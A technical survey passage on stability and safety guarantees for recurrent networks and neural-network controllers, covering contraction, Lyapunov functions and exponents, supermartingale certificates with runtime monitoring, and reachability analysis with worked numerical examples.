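| Next character, Penn Treebank (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

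Stability barely reduced performance for the simple RNNs or on the two tasks other than language modeling. For LSTMs that predict text, it raised perplexity by 18% and bits per character by over a third. The stable character-level LSTM performed no better than a stable simple RNN.

Part of this gap probably comes from Miller and Hardt's particular constraint on LSTMs, which is sufficient for stability but far from necessary. An LSTM's forget gate sets how much of its memory it keeps at each step. If that gate can reach 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row of the input gate's matrix must add up to less than 0.1, and those in each row of the forget gate's matrix to less than 0.01. Long memory requires a forget gate close to 1, which forces these weights toward zero. Miller and Hardt also kept the training settings they had tuned for the unconstrained models, which put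 the stable models at a disadvantage.

Miller and Hardt's main reply is that the unconstrained LSTMs may already be stable on real data, as their search for diverging pairs of states suggests. Two other results support this: gradients from distant inputs faded in the unconstrained models too, and training these models with a longer window brought little or no benefit. Miller and Hardt therefore conjecture that models with a finite window can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice.

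Instability did help on short sequences. On the music task, a network trained with a short window had a per-step factor of about 3.5 and predicted better than networks trained with longer windows, whose factors were closer to 1.5.

On the tasks tested, models without a guarantee seem to have made little use of distant inputs, so a guarantee had little long-term memory to remove. The experiments do not show how much a guarantee would remove on a task that depends on an event 10,000 steps earlier. Newer models also have parts with much longer memories, such as the slowest units in Mamba-2.

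### The price of remembering for 10,000 steps

Suppose a system has to keep half of an input's effect after 10,000 steps. If every difference shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ per step, then $\lambda^{10{,}000} = 0.5$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.99993. The factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ in the drift bound is then about 14,400. In general, this factor is about 1.44 times the number of steps it takes for an input's effect to halve.

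| Steps until half the effect remains | λ | Largest lasting drift | Per-step error that keeps drift below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 15ε | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145ε | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 1,440ε | 0.00069 |
| 10,000 | 0.99993 | 14,400ε | 0.00007 |

A different metric hardly changes this. If the metric has distortion $\kappa$, an input's effect can first grow by up to a factor of $\kappa$, so $\lambda$ can be slightly smaller. But the drift bound also contains $\kappa$, and for a memory of 10,000 steps the product $\kappa/(1-\lambda)$ cannot fall below about 13,600.

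Contraction this weak helps little within the system's memory span. After 10,000 steps, the bound is about 7,200ε, compared with 10,000ε for a system with $\lambda = 1$. The advantage is large only in much longer runs, such as a million steps, where the contracting system's bound is 14,400ε and the other's is 1,000,000ε.

Random errors cause less drift. In a one-dimensional system with $\lambda = 0.99993$, independent errors of size $\varepsilon$ and random sign typically add up to a drift of about $85\varepsilon$. Drift reaches the full $14{,}400\varepsilon$ if the errors always have the same sign, as they would if a learned model consistently overestimated some quantity.

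### Ways to combine memory with bounded drift

The conflict arises when useful memory and errors occupy the same directions of the state and fade at the same rate. Several designs avoid this.

A system can contract within separate regions instead of everywhere. For example, a unit with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has two stable resting points, at about 0.96 and −0.96, and can store one bit indefinitely by staying near one of them. Between 0.5 and 1, the unit contracts with a factor of at most 0.84. With a per-step error of 0.01, a unit resting at 0.96 never drifts by more than 0.063, however long the run. But near zero the unit doubles small differences, so it is not contracting overall.

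Kozachkov and colleagues mention an influential neuroscience theory of this kind, in which the brain stores memories as stable resting points. This method works for a limited number of distinct values. A quantity that can take any value has no resting point to return to, so small errors in it remain. To change a stored bit, an input must push the state out of the region around its current resting point, and a large enough error would do the same.

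A network could also contract only some directions of its state, keeping its long-term memory in a part with $\lambda = 1$. Errors in the memory would not fade, but if the memory changes only when the network writes to it, they add up per write instead of per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 writes in 10,000 steps, the memory drifts by at most 0.2, compared with up to 100 if every step added an error. The contracting part receives the memory as an input, so its drift stays bounded as long as the memory's does.

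Memory can also be stored outside the network. In Andrieu and colleagues' robot, the network only corrects each measured movement, and a separate calculation adds up the corrected movements to get the robot's position. The effect of old inputs on the network can fade quickly because the network doesn't need to store the route. But the position is a running total with $\lambda = 1$, so the network's guarantee doesn't prevent position errors from accumulating over a long drive.

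A file or database stores exact symbols, so its contents don't gradually decay, and errors enter only when the system writes or reads. But a wrong entry also stays until something corrects it, so two runs that begin with different files may never converge, even if the network that reads them contracts.

Finally, a system can restart at regular intervals from a state known to be correct. This bounds drift even when $\lambda$ is above 1. With $\lambda = 1.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, restarting every 20 steps limits drift to about 0.33 or less for a run of any length. But each restart erases everything not included in that state. If the system instead restarts from its own summary of the previous 20 steps, errors in the summary carry over. Those 20 steps can multiply a difference by 2.65, so the full cycle contracts only if writing the summary shrinks differences to less than about 38% of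 their size.

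## Lyapunov functions, Lyapunov exponents and probabilistic versions

Contraction brings runs together but does not determine where they end up. A *Lyapunov function* can show where they end up. It assigns every state a non-negative number, often compared to energy, that falls at each step until the system comes to rest. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892. *Lyapunov exponents*, also named after him, measure how fast nearby runs separate or merge, but these measurements prove much less than a Lyapunov function does.

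### Why checking one step covers a run of any length

Consider a system whose state determines its inputs, such as a robot together with its controller, so that $h_{t+1} = \phi(h_t)$. Suppose it has a resting point $\bar h$, where $\phi(\bar h) = \bar h$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, require a Lyapunov function $V$ to satisfy

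$$V(\bar h) = 0, \qquad V(h) > 0 \ \text{ for } h \neq \bar h, \qquad V(\phi(h)) \le (1-\kappa)V(h),$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. These conditions rarely hold for every possible state. Engineers therefore choose a box $B$ around the resting point and a level $\rho$, and check the conditions only on the set $S$ of states in $B$ with $V(h) < \rho$. They also check that one step from any state in $S$ lands in $B$.

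The set $S$ is invariant. If a state $h$ is in $S$, the next state lies in $B$ and its value is at most $(1-\kappa)V(h)$, which is below $\rho$. The next state is therefore also in $S$, and the same argument applies to every later state.

This argument holds for any run length $T$, because even a run of ten million steps visits only states in $S$, and the check covered all of them. Applying the inequality repeatedly also gives $V(h_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(h_0)$, so $V$ shrinks to zero and, if $V$ is continuous, the run converges to the resting point.

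Even if $V$ falls everywhere in the box, a run can still leave the box. Take the two-number system from the discussion of contraction metrics, with $V = h_1^2 + 100h_2^2$ and a box that limits both numbers to between −1 and 1. From $(0, 1)$ the system moves to $(2, 0.5)$, which is outside the box, although $V$ falls from 100 to 29. The set where $V < 1$ fits inside the box and is invariant. Li and colleagues' condition separately requires the next state to be in the box, so it also works when the sides of the box cut off part of the set. Here that raises the usable level from 1 to 7.25 and more than triples the certified area.

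### A one-number example

Let $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + 0.5h_t^3$ and $V(h) = h^2$. One step multiplies $V$ by $(0.5 + 0.5h^2)^2$. For $|h| < 0.9$ this factor is below 0.82, so $V$ falls by at least 18% per step. Every run that starts between −0.9 and 0.9 therefore stays there and converges to zero.

From 1.1, the system moves to 1.22, 1.51, 2.46 and 8.67, and passes 300 at the fifth step. The *region of attraction* of a resting point is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to that point. Here it is the interval from −1 to 1, excluding the endpoints. The certified set is slightly smaller, because a Lyapunov proof usually certifies only part of the region.

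### Disturbances and input-to-state stability

Real systems also receive pushes that the equation leaves out, and the per-step error of a learned model can count as one. A system has *input-to-state stability* if bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations and the effect of the start fades:

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \gamma(w_{\max}),$$

where the resting point is zero, $\beta$ shrinks to zero over time, and $\gamma$ depends only on the size of the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none.

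A Lyapunov function gives a bound of this kind. If a disturbance can add at most $d$ to $V$ in one step, then $V(h_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(h_t) + d$, and the geometric series gives

$$V(h_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(h_0) + \frac{d}{\kappa}.$$

Li and colleagues give the matching condition for an invariant set. The run never leaves the set with $V \le \rho$ if $d/\kappa \le \rho$ and each step stays in the box.

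In the one-number example, the interval up to 0.9 is invariant under pushes of up to 0.0855 per step. The smaller interval up to 0.577 stays invariant under pushes of up to 0.192, because the pull toward zero is strongest at its edge. The largest certified region is therefore not the most robust. A constant push of 0.2 drives the system from zero past 1, and it then diverges, so this system has input-to-state stability only for small disturbances.

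### Convergence to a point and convergence between runs

In a table, Tsukamoto and colleagues contrast Lyapunov's method, which concerns stability around a resting point, a chosen run or an invariant set, with contraction, which concerns the distance between any two runs. In the one-number example, runs starting at 0.8 and 0.9 both converge to zero, but the gap between them first grows from 0.10 to 0.16, so the system does not contract in ordinary distance on the certified interval.

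Tsukamoto and colleagues say that Lyapunov's method needs extra conditions for systems whose inputs change over time, while contraction analysis does not. Input-to-state stability allows inputs, but it limits only how far each run strays from the equilibrium, so two runs with the same inputs may stay apart within that limit.

Lyapunov's method can prove that a system converges to a set of states rather than to a single point. The system can then keep moving inside the set and retain information there.

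### Learning a Lyapunov function

Engineers can rarely write down $V$ for a system with a neural controller, so they train a second network to serve as $V$. As with neural contraction metrics, a low training error is not a proof, so training runs as a loop:

1. Propose a candidate $V$, often together with the controller.
2. Search for states where $V$ fails to fall, usually by following gradients toward larger violations.
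3. Retrain on the violating states and search again.
4. When the search finds none, have a verifier try to prove the conditions for every state in the region.

Most systems exclude a small area around the resting point, where $V$ and its changes are close to zero. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves out a small ball to avoid numbers too small for computer arithmetic. The proof then shows that runs get close to the resting point, but not that they converge to it exactly.

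The choice of training states strongly affects the size of the certified region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that random sampling almost always misses the region of attraction when the state has many variables. Even for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables, their final region filled less than 1% of the training box. They train a network to approximate a function, described in a theorem by Zubov, that rises from 0 at the resting point to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. They sample states inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarge the training box to include the farthest states that converging runs pass through.

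This first stage gave them a controller that almost worked, and the search-and-retrain loop removed the remaining violations. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. For the proofs, they extended α,β-CROWN, the verifier also used for neural contraction metrics. It ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older solver for nonlinear inequalities.

In *certified training*, the network learns from the verifier's proved worst-case bounds over small boxes of states, whereas in the basic loop it learns only from individual violations. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a controller trained this way for a *2D quadrotor* (a drone that moves in a vertical plane) took a fifth as long to verify. *LLM2Cert* (2026) instead replaces the loop's first step with a language model that proposes the certificate, which a solver or the proof checker Lean then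 checks. A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee. One of its examples is a pendulum with two state variables.

### How far verification reaches

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained functions $V$ that must fall despite disturbances of limited size. This guarantees that a run ends up within a fixed distance of the resting point and stays there. The table shows how long it took to verify that $V$ falls when $V$ is a two-layer network.

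| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues' verifier (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | About 16 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | About 107 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | Over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

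Going from four variables to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. The timings come from different machines, so the trend is rough, but if it continued, a system with ten variables would take weeks.

The verifier divides the region into boxes and splits each box where its bounds are too loose. In the worst case, with simple bounds, a tenfold finer tolerance requires $10^n$ times as many boxes for $n$ state variables. Wei and colleagues prove that bounds on second derivatives reduce this factor to $10^{n/2}$. For eight variables, the factor falls from a hundred million to ten thousand, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

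A proof may also cover very little. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) certifies regions of attraction for controllers that keep a machine on a path. Each region has an inner layer, and sampling gives the highest level this layer could reach before touching a constraint. Verification reached 84% and 90% of that level in two cases but only about a tenth for a quadrotor, and the paper calls the quadrotor's layer negligible. Verification took 2 to 60 minutes per case.

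The equations in the proof may also differ from those of the machine. In the quadrotor benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network trained to approximate the physics replaces the real equations. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but a successful proof applies only to the approximation.

*SCORE* (2026) uses a statistical estimate instead of a proof, which let it handle systems with up to 500 variables. It samples states, measures how fast $V$ changes at each, and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the highest rate of change anywhere in the region. If the estimate is negative by a safe margin, the method concludes with high statistical confidence that $V$ decreases throughout the region. That confidence depends on assumptions about the sampling and about how $V$ behaves near its worst point,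 so the method could miss a small, isolated area where $V$ does not decrease.

### Stability conditions for LSTMs and state-space models

Recurrent networks have far too many state variables for this kind of search, but their equations sometimes give a guarantee directly. An LSTM updates each number in its memory cell by

$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t,$$

where the forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the new content $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The forget gate is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the current input and the network's previous output. The output is always between −1 and 1, so if the inputs are bounded, $s$ has some maximum $s_{\max}$. It follows that once $|c|$ is at most $1 + e^{s_{\max}}$, it can never exceed that value. For $s_{\max} = 5$ the limit is about 149.

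Every LSTM with bounded inputs therefore has a bounded invariant set, so its state can't grow without limit, however long it runs. But the set may be much larger than the range of states that occurred in training. Boundedness also doesn't guarantee that runs converge. That takes a stricter condition, such as Miller and Hardt's limits on the gate weights.

For state-space models, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that small changes inside a Mamba block do not grow exponentially. The block multiplies each number in its state by

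$$\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A},$$

where $A$ is never positive and the step size $\Delta_t$ is never negative. Every factor is therefore at most 1. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average of $\Delta_t A$ over the run for the slowest-fading number, which cannot be positive.

Despite the title, the proof does not construct a Lyapunov function. One is easy to add for this part of the model, because the distance between two states under the same factors and inputs never grows. But that distance may not shrink either. If the exponent is zero, a difference can last forever, so per-step errors can add up without limit.

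The proof takes the factors $\alpha_t$ as given, although Mamba computes them from its input. If a number in the state is 100 and a slightly different input changes its factor from 0.99 to 0.98, the next value differs by 1. The theorem does not bound this effect. The theorem also covers only a single block. In a full model, a change in one block alters the next block's inputs, and when the model generates text, a changed token alters all later inputs.

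Halloran and colleagues tested whether Mamba tolerates the rounding errors of low-precision arithmetic. Switching to two common 16-bit formats changed the accuracy of Mamba models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41. After low-precision fine-tuning, however, Mamba deviated less than the transformers. These experiments don't test long runs, and Mamba-2, which the theorem also covers, can fail soon after a sequence exceeds its training length.

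### Lyapunov exponents

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of a tiny difference along a run:

$$\chi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\log\|J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\|.$$

Multiplying the Jacobians directly soon produces numbers too large or too small for a computer. The usual method starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by one Jacobian, records the logarithm of its new length, and rescales it to length 1 before the next step. The average of the logarithms approaches $\chi$. Repeating this with several vectors, kept perpendicular to one another, gives the full *Lyapunov spectrum*, one exponent for each dimension of the state.

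Vogt and colleagues compute this spectrum for recurrent networks that receive inputs. They note that most earlier machine learning work looked only at the largest exponent and at networks without input. Different inputs can produce different Jacobians, so an exponent measured on one kind of input may not hold for another.

In the one-number example, a negative exponent measured on some runs does not guarantee that other runs converge. The slope of the map near zero is 0.5, so every run that converges to zero has $\chi = \log 0.5 = -0.69$. A researcher could measure this exponent from a million random starts between −1 and 1 and get the same answer each time, yet a run from 1.01 diverges.

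The average can also hide large temporary growth. A tiny difference in a run that starts at 0.999 grows about 280-fold in the first ten steps before it begins to shrink, even though the exponent is −0.69. A disturbance during those steps could push the run past 1.

For systems that settle into a lasting pattern of motion, a theorem by Oseledets ensures that almost all starting states share the same exponent. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero under random sampling. Exceptions may still exist, and states chosen by an adversary or produced by a feedback loop are not random samples. A finite run also gives only an estimate of the exponent, which is defined as a limit over infinite time. The exponent therefore describes typical runs but does not guarantee how any particular run will behave.

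### Why networks that reproduce chaos have exploding gradients

Some models need a positive exponent. Weather, for example, is chaotic, and *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) explains that a network must have a positive exponent to reproduce a chaotic system.

Jonas Mikhaeil, Zahra Monfared and Daniel Durstewitz prove in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that training gradients explode for almost every run that settles into chaos, in simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The gradient contains the same Jacobian product as $\chi$, and this product grows like $e^{\chi T}$ when $\chi$ is positive. If a network instead settles at a stable fixed point or into a stable cycle, its gradients stay bounded.

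No change of architecture avoids this. A network designed to rule out positive Lyapunov exponents has well-behaved gradients, but it cannot reproduce chaos. Gradient *clipping*, a common remedy that caps the size of the gradient, worked poorly in their experiments, even with LSTMs.

They changed the training procedure instead. Every $\tau$ steps, they reset the network's state to one calculated from the true data, which also cuts the gradient. They recommend setting $\tau$ near the *predictability time*, the time a small error takes to double, which is $\log 2/\chi$. For temperature records from a weather station in Jena, Germany, $\chi$ was about 0.017 per step, so the predictability time was about 41 steps. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, an LSTM did well with resets every 30 steps and poorly with resets every 5 or every 200. Resetting to zero, or carrying over the network's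 own state, ruined the results.

They judged success by whether the network visited the right states and had the right mix of frequencies, because no model can follow one chaotic run for long. In a bounded chaotic system, a positive Lyapunov exponent means that two nearby runs separate exponentially until they are as far apart as any two typical states. The state itself does not grow without limit.

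### Probability bounds over unlimited time

In a random system, a single unlucky step can raise $V$, so no function may fall at every step. A *supermartingale certificate* only has to fall or stay level on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t] \le V(h_t).$$

If $V$ is never negative, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that it ever reaches a level $c$:

$$P(V(h_t) \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{V(h_0)}{c}.$$

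To see why, suppose each run stops when $V$ first reaches $c$. At any given time, the average of $V$ over all runs, stopped or not, is still at most $V(h_0)$. If a share $p$ of runs has reached $c$, those runs alone contribute at least $pc$ to the average, so $p$ is at most $V(h_0)/c$. This bound holds at every time, so it also holds for runs of unlimited length. If $V$ starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most 1%.

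*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step, the robot moves 0.01 toward the target with probability 3/4 or 0.01 away from it with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot reaches the target with probability 1.

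A different function bounds the chance that the robot slips far behind its starting point on the way. Let $k$ be how many steps the robot is behind its start, and let $V = 3^k$. A slip triples $V$ and a forward step divides it by 3, so the average factor is $\tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac13 = 1$. Since $V$ starts at 1, the chance that the robot is ever 5 steps behind its start is at most 1 in 243, and for 10 steps at most 1 in 59,049.

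*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) studies regions with such a bound on the probability of leaving them. It also proves a converse, that for a broad class of long-run properties, suitable certificates always exist with bounds as close as desired to the true probability. Finding one can still be hard.

### Why a constant risk makes failure certain

The robot's total risk is small because it moves away from danger, so it becomes less likely to fall behind its start as it advances. Many systems don't move away from danger in this way. If a system has at least a probability $p$ of leaving the safe set in the next step from every safe state, its chance of staying safe for $T$ steps is at most $(1-p)^T$, which falls to zero as $T$ grows. With $p = 0.001$, this bound is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000.

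For such a system, the only valid bound on the chance of ever failing is 100%. To keep that chance below 100%, the risks of the individual steps must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. For example, a risk of $0.01/t^2$ at step $t$ adds up to 1.6% over unlimited time. The risk can also stay at exactly zero if the noise is limited in size, as in the one-number example with pushes of at most 0.0855.

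A contracting system can still leave its safe set. Let $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is normally distributed, and call a state safe if $|h| \le 1$. Because the noise can be arbitrarily large, every step carries some risk, and the system will eventually leave the safe set. This takes about 2,000 steps on average if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ steps if the standard deviation is 0.1.

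A bound for a fixed run length is therefore more useful here, and *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) switches to one when noise is unbounded. The certificate $V$ may then rise slightly on average. If its average rise is at most $c$ per step, it starts at $V(h_0)$, and it is at least 1 in unsafe states, the chance of failure within $T$ steps is at most $V(h_0) + cT$. With a start of 0.01 and a rise of one millionth per step, the bound is 2% for 10,000 steps, but it reaches 100% and becomes useless at around a million steps.

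### When the model behind the certificate is wrong

All of these probabilities come from a model of the system. Giacobbe and colleagues add a hill to their robot's route that makes slipping more likely between distances 3 and 7. Even a slight slope violates the original condition there, because average progress drops below 0.005 per step. The original proof then no longer applies, although the robot will not necessarily fail, because on a gentle slope it still moves forward on average.

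They therefore built a monitor that tests the condition while the system runs. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that $V$ will fall more slowly than promised. If the monitor bets everything on each step, a slip multiplies its money by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. At the promised slip rate of 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1, so the money is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 units at that rate is at most 1%.

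A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. In practice, the monitor bets smaller amounts and adjusts them based on the data so far. Giving more weight to recent steps and nearby states helped it detect problems confined to one area, such as the hill. The monitor requires observations of the state and a bound on how far $V$ can fall in one step. It has no comparable limit on missed violations, and an alarm may come only after the robot has slipped many times.

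## Computing every state a neural network system can reach

*Reachability analysis* checks all runs from a set of possible starting states in advance, whereas a runtime monitor can raise an alarm only once a run has started to go wrong. It computes the set of states the system can be in after each step. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, no run of that length can reach one. Engineers can use the method on systems for which they have found neither a Lyapunov function nor a contraction metric. But the computed sets often grow from step to step even when the sets of states the system can actually reach do not, which limits how long a run the method can cover.

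### Why an over-approximation can be a proof

The *reachable set* $R_t$ contains every state that the system can be in after $t$ steps. Let $H_0$ be the set of possible starts and $X$ the set of possible inputs, including any disturbances of limited size. Then

$$R_0 = H_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{\phi(h,x) : h \in R_t,\ x \in X\}.$$

For a system with a neural controller, computing these sets exactly usually takes far too long. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) therefore computes an *over-approximation*, a simpler set $\hat R_t$ that is guaranteed to contain $R_t$. Each set $\hat R_{t+1}$ must contain every state the system can reach from $\hat R_t$, so if $\hat R_t$ contains all the states reachable at step $t$, then $\hat R_{t+1}$ contains all those reachable at step $t+1$, and so on for the whole run.

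If the over-approximations contain no unsafe states at any step up to $T$, neither do the true reachable sets inside them, so the system is safe for $T$ steps. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the states in the overlap.

The choice of shape determines how closely $\hat R_t$ can fit:

- A *box* gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. It is cheap to compute, but it can't record that two variables rise and fall together.
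- A *zonotope* is the set of all points $c + Gz$, where $c$ is the center, $G$ is a matrix and every number in $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Its sides can point in any direction.
- A *Taylor model* expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error of the polynomial. It can follow curved sets.

### Linear bounds on a network

CROWN, a widely used method for bounding a network's output, replaces each nonlinear unit with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. Take a ReLU unit, which computes $\max(0,s)$ from its input $s$, and suppose that $s$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. If $\ell < 0 < u$, the bounds are

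$$\alpha s \;\le\; \max(0,s) \;\le\; \frac{u(s-\ell)}{u-\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

For example, let $f(s) = \max(0,s) - 0.5s$ with $s$ between −1 and 3. The true range of $f$ is 0 to 1.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 to 3 for the first and −1.5 to 0.5 for the second, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 3.5. This range is too wide because it ignores that both terms depend on the same $s$. Replacing $\max(0,s)$ with its upper line, $0.75s + 0.75$, preserves that dependence. Subtracting $0.5s$ then leaves $0.25s + 0.75$, which is at most 1.5. The lower line, $\alpha s$, leaves $(\alpha - 0.5)s$, which is 0 if $\alpha = 0.5$, so the linear bounds give the exact range here.

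With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound would have been −1.5, which is valid but loose. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that tighten the bound, and the proof remains valid even if the slopes it finds are poor.

In a network with many layers, CROWN works backward from the output, substituting one layer's lines at a time until it has bounds in terms of the network's input. Li and colleagues note that this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

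If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN uses *branch and bound*, which splits the input range, bounds each part, and splits again only where the proof fails. In the example with $\alpha = 0$, one split at $s = 0$ is enough, because the ReLU is exactly linear on each side. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

Splitting the input range works poorly for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. For these, the verifier can split on individual ReLUs, assuming in one branch that a unit's input is positive and in the other that it is negative. The "β" in the name refers to the technique that includes these assumptions in the linear bounds. With $m$ undecided ReLUs, there can be $2^m$ combinations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer addition that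 discards parts of the search early, which can more than halve the running time when verifying a neural Lyapunov function.

A controller also acts on a physical system, or *plant*, and the bounds have to account for how the control depends on the plant's state. Suppose the plant is $h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t$ and the controller outputs $u_t = -0.5h_t$. If $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that computes the range of $u_t$ separately and then combines every control with every state gets −1.5 to 1.5. If it repeated this, its computed set would grow by half at every step, although the true set shrinks by half. Everett and colleagues avoid this by keeping the bounds on the control as linear functions of the state.

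Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, also use CROWN's bounds, but track only the lower and upper limit of each variable. These limits follow their own equations, so one simulation with twice as many variables gives a box for every moment of the run. This is fast enough to repeat for many small starting sets.

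### The wrapping effect

Even when each step's box is as small as possible, the boxes can grow without limit. For example, a system with two state variables might start anywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, then rotate its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. Rotation preserves distances, so the state is never further than $\sqrt2$ from the origin.

After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of $\sqrt2$. The system cannot reach the box's four corner regions, but the next step rotates the whole box, including those regions. Each step therefore multiplies the half-width by $\sqrt2$, and after 20 steps it is $\sqrt2^{\,20} = 1{,}024$.

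The table also shows a system that shrinks its state by 10% at each step as well as rotating it.

| Step | Rotation only: true half-width | Rotation only: computed | With 10% shrinking: true | With 10% shrinking: computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 0.35 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.12 | 124 |

The second system contracts in ordinary distance with $\lambda = 0.9$, but its computed boxes grow by 27% per step. They would stop growing only if the system shrank its state by at least 29% per step. The boxes grow because fitting a simple shape around the set at every step adds error, and this accumulation of error is called the *wrapping effect*.

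### Remedies and their price

Zonotopes remove the problem in this example. A linear step with matrix $W$ maps the zonotope $c + Gz$ exactly to another zonotope, $Wc + WGz$. Nonlinear steps are harder because the method adds a column to $G$ to cover the uncertainty of each undecided ReLU, so the description grows over a long run. Tools limit this growth by merging columns, which brings back some wrapping.

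Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, use flat-faced shapes to enclose the reachable states and choose the directions of the faces from the network's own weight matrices. They tested this on a quadrotor with six state variables over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, from a small starting set at most 0.1 wide in any variable. The computed sets fit tightly, but the method took 214 seconds and solved 426 optimization problems, while a box-based method took 19 seconds and solved 144.

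Another remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. Everett and colleagues combined splitting with fast linear bounds and got sets ten times as tight as those of the leading earlier method, in half the time. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when verifying Lyapunov functions. Splitting also doesn't stop the computed sets from growing, because every piece expands at the same rate. In the rotation example, keeping the boxes within 0.1 of the true set for 20 steps would take about 105 million starting pieces.

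Bounding several steps at once avoids fitting a shape after each one. Twenty rotations by 45 degrees make two and a half full turns, which map the square onto itself, so a single box fitted at the end has a half-width of exactly 1. For a neural system, the tool chains copies of the network and plant together and bounds the last output directly from the starting set, as Entesari and Fazlyab also do. Bounding the set at step $t$ then takes $t$ copies, so covering every step up to $T$ takes about $T^2/2$ copies in total. For 10,000 steps that is 50 million, compared with 10,000 for the step-by-step method. A longer chain also contains more undecided ReLUs, each with its own approximation error.

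Developers can instead train a controller so that its reachable sets are easy to bound. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, computed these sets with CROWN during training and penalized large ones. A simple vehicle moved almost identically under controllers trained with a strong and a weak penalty, but the computed sets were much tighter with the strong penalty.

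### Recurrent networks

A verifier for a recurrent network has to follow the network's state from step to step. The direct method is *unrolling*, which copies the network once per step and connects each copy's state to the next, producing an ordinary network without recurrence. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, point out that verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so unrolling is practical only for small networks and short sequences.

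They replace the copies with a bound on the state. Take a network with one memory unit that updates as $m_{t+1} = \max(0, m_t + x_t)$, where $m_1 = 0$ and the inputs $x_t$ lie between −3 and 3. The proposed bound is $m_t \le 3(t-1)$. It holds at the start, and if it holds at step $t$, the next value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so it holds at step $t+1$. An ordinary network verifier can check this implication on a single copy of the network, with $t$ as an extra input. The tool then uses the bound to check the output, for example that it never exceeds 15 over five steps.

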